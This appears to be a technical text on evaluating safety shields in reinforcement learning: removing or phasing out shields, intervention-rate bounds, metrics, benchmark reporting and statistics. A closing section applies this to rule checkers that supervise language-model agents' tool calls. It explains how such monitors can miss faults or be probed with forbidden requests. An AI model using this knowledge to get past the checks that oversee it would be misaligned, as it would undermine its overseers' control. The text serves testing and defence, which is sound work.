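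An agent that keeps learning after the shield is removed can make up for some of this. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, agents learned six tasks over 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an on-policy algorithm. Some agents had a shield for the first 1,000 episodes and none after that. For others, the probability of applying the shield fell gradually from 1 to 0. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation, averaged over the six tasks.

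| Shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out | 27 | 5 |

Here, even the agents that lost their shield abruptly ended up safer than those that never had one, the opposite of the result in *Snake*. Differences in method probably explain much of the contrast. Könighofer and colleagues removed the shield from a policy that had stopped changing, whereas these agents kept learning from their mistakes for thousands of episodes after losing it. Their policy had also already found the goal by the time the shield was removed, which unshielded agents rarely did in these tasks.

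Phasing out the shield worked far better than removing it suddenly, because the agent experienced the consequences of a few unsafe actions at a time while the shield still blocked most of them. But phasing out doesn't guarantee safety. If the shield on the track is active at a randomly chosen 90 per cent of steps, the random walker falls in 17 per cent of rollouts, because it repeatedly proposes "left" in cell 1 and needs to get past the shield only once. The agents trained with a phased-out shield had few violations because they had mostly stopped proposing unsafe actions by the time the shield weakened.

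### Testing a policy before removing its shield

A designer can estimate the risk of removal while the shield is still on. Until the shield first intervenes, a shielded run and an unshielded run of the same policy are identical. An unshielded run can therefore violate the specification only if the shield would have intervened at some point. For a shield that rules out every violation,

probability of a violation without the shield ≤ probability of at least one intervention per episode

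For a shield that tolerates some risk, the designer has to add the probability of a violation under the shield to the right-hand side.

For the random walker on the track, both sides of the bound are 80 per cent, because every blocked move would have led directly over the cliff. In other cases the bound can be far too high, because a blocked action might not have led to a violation. The policy from the start of this section, which proposes "left" only in cell 1, triggers the shield in every episode, so it would fail the test despite its 100 per cent success rate.

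If the shield never intervenes in 3,000 episodes, the tester can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that it would intervene in at most about one episode in 1,000. This holds only if the policy stays fixed during the test and the start states and surroundings match those in deployment. A policy trained under a mask could not choose blocked actions, so during the test the tester has to let it choose from the full list of actions and have the shield replace the forbidden ones.

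Training can aim directly at a low probability of intervention. Suppose an episode on the track, with γ = 1, ends at the first intervention and costs the agent a penalty c. If p is the probability of an intervention, the agent's expected return is at most (1 − p) − cp. "Always go right" earns 1, the highest possible return. A learner that comes within ε of it must therefore satisfy

p ≤ ε / (1 + c)

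With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the shield intervenes in at most 5 per cent of episodes, so without the shield the policy violates the specification in at most 5 per cent.

SAILR, an algorithm that Wagener, Boots and Cheng proposed in 2021, trains policies to be safe without its intervention mechanism. It compares the estimated risk of each proposed action with that of the action a backup policy would choose. If the proposed action is too much riskier, the backup policy takes over, and the learner receives a penalty and treats the episode as over. The guarantee for the final policy requires a backup policy that is itself safe enough from the start state, sufficiently accurate risk estimates, and a learner that comes close to the best return in the modified task. The last condition is hard to verify for a neural network, so a designer would still need to count interventions.

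### Keeping, phasing out or removing the shield

If the specification tolerates no violations, the designer should keep the shield unless someone can prove that the policy is safe without it. Counting how often the shield intervenes, even over many episodes, gives only statistical evidence that the policy is safe.

| Choice | When it is suitable | How to train | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the shield | No violation is acceptable, or the policy depends on the shield. | Train under the shield that will be in use, with the same fallback rule. | Measure violations and return with that shield on, and repeat the test whenever the shield changes. |
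| Phase it out | Violations during learning do no harm, as in a simulator, and the shield is stricter than the task requires. | Lower the probability of applying the shield while the policy keeps learning. | Count violations at each stage, then fix the policy and count them again with the shield off. |
| Remove it | The policy has to run alone, and the specification tolerates a stated risk. | Penalize blocked proposals, or end the episode when one occurs. | Fix the policy and count the episodes in which the shield intervenes, then run it in a simulator without the shield. |

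## Measuring safety and performance separately

A system needs separate evidence for safety and for performance, whether the designer keeps the shield or removes it. A tester can measure both from the same rollouts with the right comparisons.

### What to compare

A shielded agent's success rate depends on the policy, the shield and the fallback action. To separate their effects, the tester can run five combinations from the same start states. The table shows these combinations for the six-cell track with a limit of 8 steps. The trained policy proposes "left" in cell 1 and "right" everywhere else, and the shield replaces "left" in cell 1 with "right".

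| Run | Falls | Reaches the goal in time | What a comparison with the shielded trained policy isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy with the shield | 0% | 100% | – |
| Random policy with the shield | 0% | 36% | The effect of training |
| Trained policy without the shield | 100% | 0% | The effect of the shield on this policy |
| Fallback action "right" at every step | 0% | 100% | What the policy adds to the fallback |
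| Best safe policy | 0% | 100% | The return still missing |

Training raised the success rate from 36 to 100 per cent but did not improve safety, since the random policy under the shield never falls either. The fallback alone does as well as the trained policy, so this task did not require training. If the fallback were "stay", an agent using only the fallback would never leave cell 1.

Shi, He and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies*, give an example in which the fallback matters at every step. Their shield for a quadcopter computes a safe command from the attitude angle η and the angular velocity ω:

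κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω

If the neural network's command differs from the fallback command κ, given by a one-line formula, by more than 0.59, the shield executes κ instead. The executed command is always within 0.59 of κ, so the formula could account for much of a smooth flight. Measuring how much requires a run with the formula alone. Shi and colleagues replaced their neural policies with the shields and concluded that safe and stable operation needs both the policies and the shields.

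A program can compute the best safe policy only for small models. For larger ones, the tester can use the best known safe controller instead, but the measured gap between its performance and the shielded policy's may then be smaller than the true gap. The gap also doesn't separate the loss caused by the shield's strictness from the loss caused by the policy itself.

To measure the effect of training under the shield, the tester has to train a second policy without the shield, on the same training budget, and run both policies with the shield on. Switching the shield off for a finished policy does not measure this effect.

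### What each measure can hide

| Measure | Definition | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Share of episodes in which the system enters a forbidden state | Harm outside the specification, and runs that stayed safe by doing nothing |
| Return | Average reward per episode | Rare disasters, and penalties that only some of the methods pay |
| Task success | Share of episodes that complete the task within a stated time | The cost of completing it |
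| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the shield changes the proposed action | How much each change affects the task |
| Share of actions allowed | Share of the available actions that the shield permits, averaged over the states visited | Whether the task needed the blocked ones |
| Stuck runs | Share of episodes in which the shield permits no action | Agents that keep moving but make no progress |
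| Time per decision | Time the shield takes to answer a proposal | Slow cases behind a low average |

For example, the faulty shield that bars cell 4 of the track permits four of the six actions in cells 1 to 3, but it makes the task impossible.

The intervention rate is more informative if the tester also counts how many interventions were necessary, as Shi and colleagues did. Across their control systems, shields from an earlier method intervened on average 1.5 times as often as theirs, and a smaller share of those interventions was necessary.

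Evaluations should count two kinds of stuck runs separately. In the first, the shield blocks every action and the run stops. In the second, the agent moves back and forth until time runs out, as happens on the track with the policy that always proposes "left". A log that records only blocked runs would list the second kind as safe, without showing that the agent was stuck.

Timing results depend on the hardware and on which computations are counted. Scarbro and Mangal timed their shields on a server processor and excluded the controller's own computation time. One of their shields averaged 384 milliseconds per decision in the largest task. It would probably take longer on a robot's small onboard computer.

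### How a published benchmark reports the results

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of enforcing safety: masking unsafe actions, replacing them, and projecting them onto the nearest safe action. All three used the same safe set, so a more cautious model in one method could not explain differences in performance. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to stabilize a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. They trained five versions of standard learning algorithms with ten random seeds each.

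The table shows some of the quadrotor results, averaged over 30 test episodes. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Learner | Safety method | Reward | Intervention rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, discrete actions | None | −0.11 | – | 0.00 |
| PPO, discrete actions | Random safe replacement, with a penalty in training | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO, discrete actions | Projection, trained on executed actions | −0.44 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
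| SAC | None | −0.88 | – | 0.96 |
| SAC | Random safe replacement | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| SAC | Projection | −0.20 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| SAC | Fixed safety controller as fallback | −0.21 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

Every shielded agent in the quadrotor tests had a violation rate of zero, so they cannot be ranked by that measure. Their average rewards ranged from −0.44 to −0.05. The unshielded PPO agent also had no violations, but 30 episodes without a violation are compatible with violations in up to 9.5 per cent of episodes. For the shielded agents, the proof gives much stronger assurance than the 30 episodes do.

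Krasowski and colleagues observe that a lower intervention rate often goes with a higher reward. In the SAC results, however, projection changed three times as many actions as the fixed safety controller, and the rewards were almost equal. For replacement and projection, the benchmark defines the intervention rate as the share of steps with a changed action. For masking, it compares the size of the safe action set with its size at the quadrotor's resting point, so the masking figures are not comparable with the others.

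The reward curves leave out the penalty that some agents received for interventions during training. This is good practice, because otherwise an agent could appear to fly worse just for having been penalized. Averages over the five learners need more caution. Replacement was best on average, but masking earned the highest reward with TD3 (−0.16) and close to the lowest with PPO on continuous actions (−0.43).

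Krasowski and colleagues tested neither a random policy under the shield nor the safety controller by itself. Both tasks require keeping a system near a resting point, which a safety controller may already do fairly well. The benchmark therefore compares the safety methods with each other but does not show how much the learned policies added.

### Reporting stuck runs and thresholds

Scarbro and Mangal count stuck runs separately and give a confidence interval for every rate. In their version of the Refuel task, the agent cannot directly observe whether any fuel is left. Each row gives the results of 200 rollouts. The threshold is the minimum probability of being safe that an action must have for the shield to allow it.

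| Shield | Threshold | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled set of beliefs | 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Latest report | 0.90 | 0% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| Single belief | 0.90 | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Single belief | 0.50 | 0.5% | 37.5% | 62% |
| Latest report | 0.50 | 3% | 0% | 97% |

Three shields had no failures, but one of them blocked every run before it finished. The "safe" column counts runs that last 30 steps without failing or getting stuck, whether or not the agent makes progress, so it doesn't measure task success.

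The threshold can also determine which shield looks best. In the TaxiNet task, the envelope shield did better than the single-belief shield when each used its lowest-failure threshold. When each used the threshold with the most safe runs, the single-belief shield completed 63 per cent of runs and the envelope shield 53 per cent, but the single-belief shield also failed more often (36 against 25.5 per cent). A fair report shows the results for all thresholds, or uses one set of rollouts to choose the threshold and another to measure the rates.

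### What 1,000 rollouts can establish

Suppose a tester runs the random policy on the shielded track 1,000 times, independently, and sees no falls and 360 arrivals within 8 steps.

If the true probability of a violation per episode is p, the chance of seeing none in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

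With n = 1,000 the bound is 0.3 per cent. (The two-sided intervals that Scarbro and Mangal use would reach 0.37 per cent, because they reserve half of the 5 per cent for errors in the other direction.) A system that runs 1,000 episodes a day could therefore average three violations a day and still be consistent with the test. To support a limit of one violation in a million episodes, the tester would need about three million rollouts without a violation.

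This bound is much weaker than a valid proof, so the rollouts serve mainly to test the implementation.

The success rate is much easier to measure. Its 95 per cent interval is approximately

0.36 ± 1.96 · √(0.36 · 0.64 / 1,000) = 0.36 ± 0.03

so the true rate is probably between 33 and 39 per cent. This precision is enough for most comparisons. With "stay" as the fallback, the random policy arrives in time in 25 per cent of episodes, 11 points fewer. With 1,000 rollouts for each fallback, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 points. With 100 each it is about 13 points, and the tester could not be sure which fallback was better.

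These formulas require independent samples, and what counts as one sample depends on the claim. A thousand rollouts of one trained network measure only that network, because training again with a different random seed may produce a much worse policy. For a claim about the training method, each training run is one sample. If ten runs all produce good policies, the method could still fail in up to 26 per cent of runs.

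### Why one policy cannot stand in for all

More rollouts of the same policy make the estimate for that policy more precise but don't extend it to other policies. Strong safety, as Heck and colleagues define it, is a claim about every policy. Because a single policy visits only some of the states, testing it can miss a fault in the shield.

Suppose the shield for the car that drives towards a wall has one wrong entry, which lets the car coast when it is two cells from the wall at speed 2. The car starts at rest, 20 cells away. A cautious driver who always proposes speed 1 never reaches speed 2 and never crashes. A reckless driver who always proposes the highest possible speed doesn't crash either, because the shield's braking takes the car through other states. Either driver could complete a million rollouts without a violation. But a driver who proposes speed 1 twice and speed 2 from then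 on always reaches the faulty entry after ten steps and crashes two steps later.

A program that checks every state and action of this small model would find the fault. For larger systems without a proof, a tester can search for a harmful policy, for example by training an agent with a reward for each violation it causes under the shield. Any violation the agent causes disproves the claim about all policies, but finding none doesn't prove it, since a better search might find one.

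Scarbro and Mangal ran a similar search over sensor errors instead of policies, looking for error rates within the measured intervals that would make their shielded agent fail as often as possible. In TaxiNet, the shield that samples beliefs failed in 34.5 per cent of runs under the rates they found, compared with 26.5 per cent under randomly chosen ones. But in the Obstacle task, the single-belief shield failed less often under the rates from the search (12 per cent of runs) than under random ones (16 per cent). The search had targeted the envelope shield, and the rates it found were not the worst for the single-belief shield. Chance may also explain part of the difference.

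### Errors to look for in a claim

A count of violations with the shield on is weak evidence that the agent learned to act safely. In the quadrotor benchmark, SAC with projection had no violations, but the projection was still changing 52 per cent of the agent's actions, so the agent had not learned to propose safe actions. The intervention rate and a simulated test without the shield are better evidence.

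A return reported without a baseline is hard to interpret. If a shielded robot delivers 90 per cent of its parcels, a random policy under the same shield might deliver 5 per cent or 85 per cent. If the only baseline is an unshielded agent that keeps crashing, the shielded agent wins easily, even if the fallback alone would have done just as well.

Leaving out stuck runs can distort both the safety and performance results. If the success rate counts only the runs that finished, a shield that leaves nine runs in ten stuck can appear to have a success rate of 100 per cent. The denominator should be the number of runs started.

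Unequal training budgets can make a method look better than it is. The budget includes training any learned fallback, the data used to estimate the model, and the time spent choosing thresholds. Even equal numbers of training steps don't make the comparison completely fair. Krasowski and colleagues gave each learner the same number of steps with and without a safety method, but the safety methods also used a model of the dynamics that the unshielded agents did not have. The comparison is still useful to someone who has such a model, but it doesn't show that shielding would save effort for someone who has to build one.

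### Rule checkers for language-model agents

The same questions apply to a program that checks the tool calls of a language-model agent, such as requests to read a file or send a message. The chip maker NVIDIA describes a product called OpenShell, in which a supervisor outside the agent's process checks outgoing requests against a set of access rules. It can let the agent read through an interface but not write through it. According to NVIDIA, a blocked agent can propose a rule change, which a person then has to approve. These features control which requests get through, so a buyer would need separate evidence that the agent still completes its work. A test could give the agent the same tasks with and without the checker, in an isolated copy of the system, and count forbidden requests that got through, completed tasks, and tasks that stalled at a block or while waiting for approval. A script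 that sends random and deliberately forbidden requests would test the checker without a language model. The baseline for task completion is a checker that refuses every request, under which compliance is perfect but the agent completes no task that needs a tool. If a person approves a rule change during a task, the tester should count compliance with the original rules separately, because a request that broke them would otherwise be counted as compliant.
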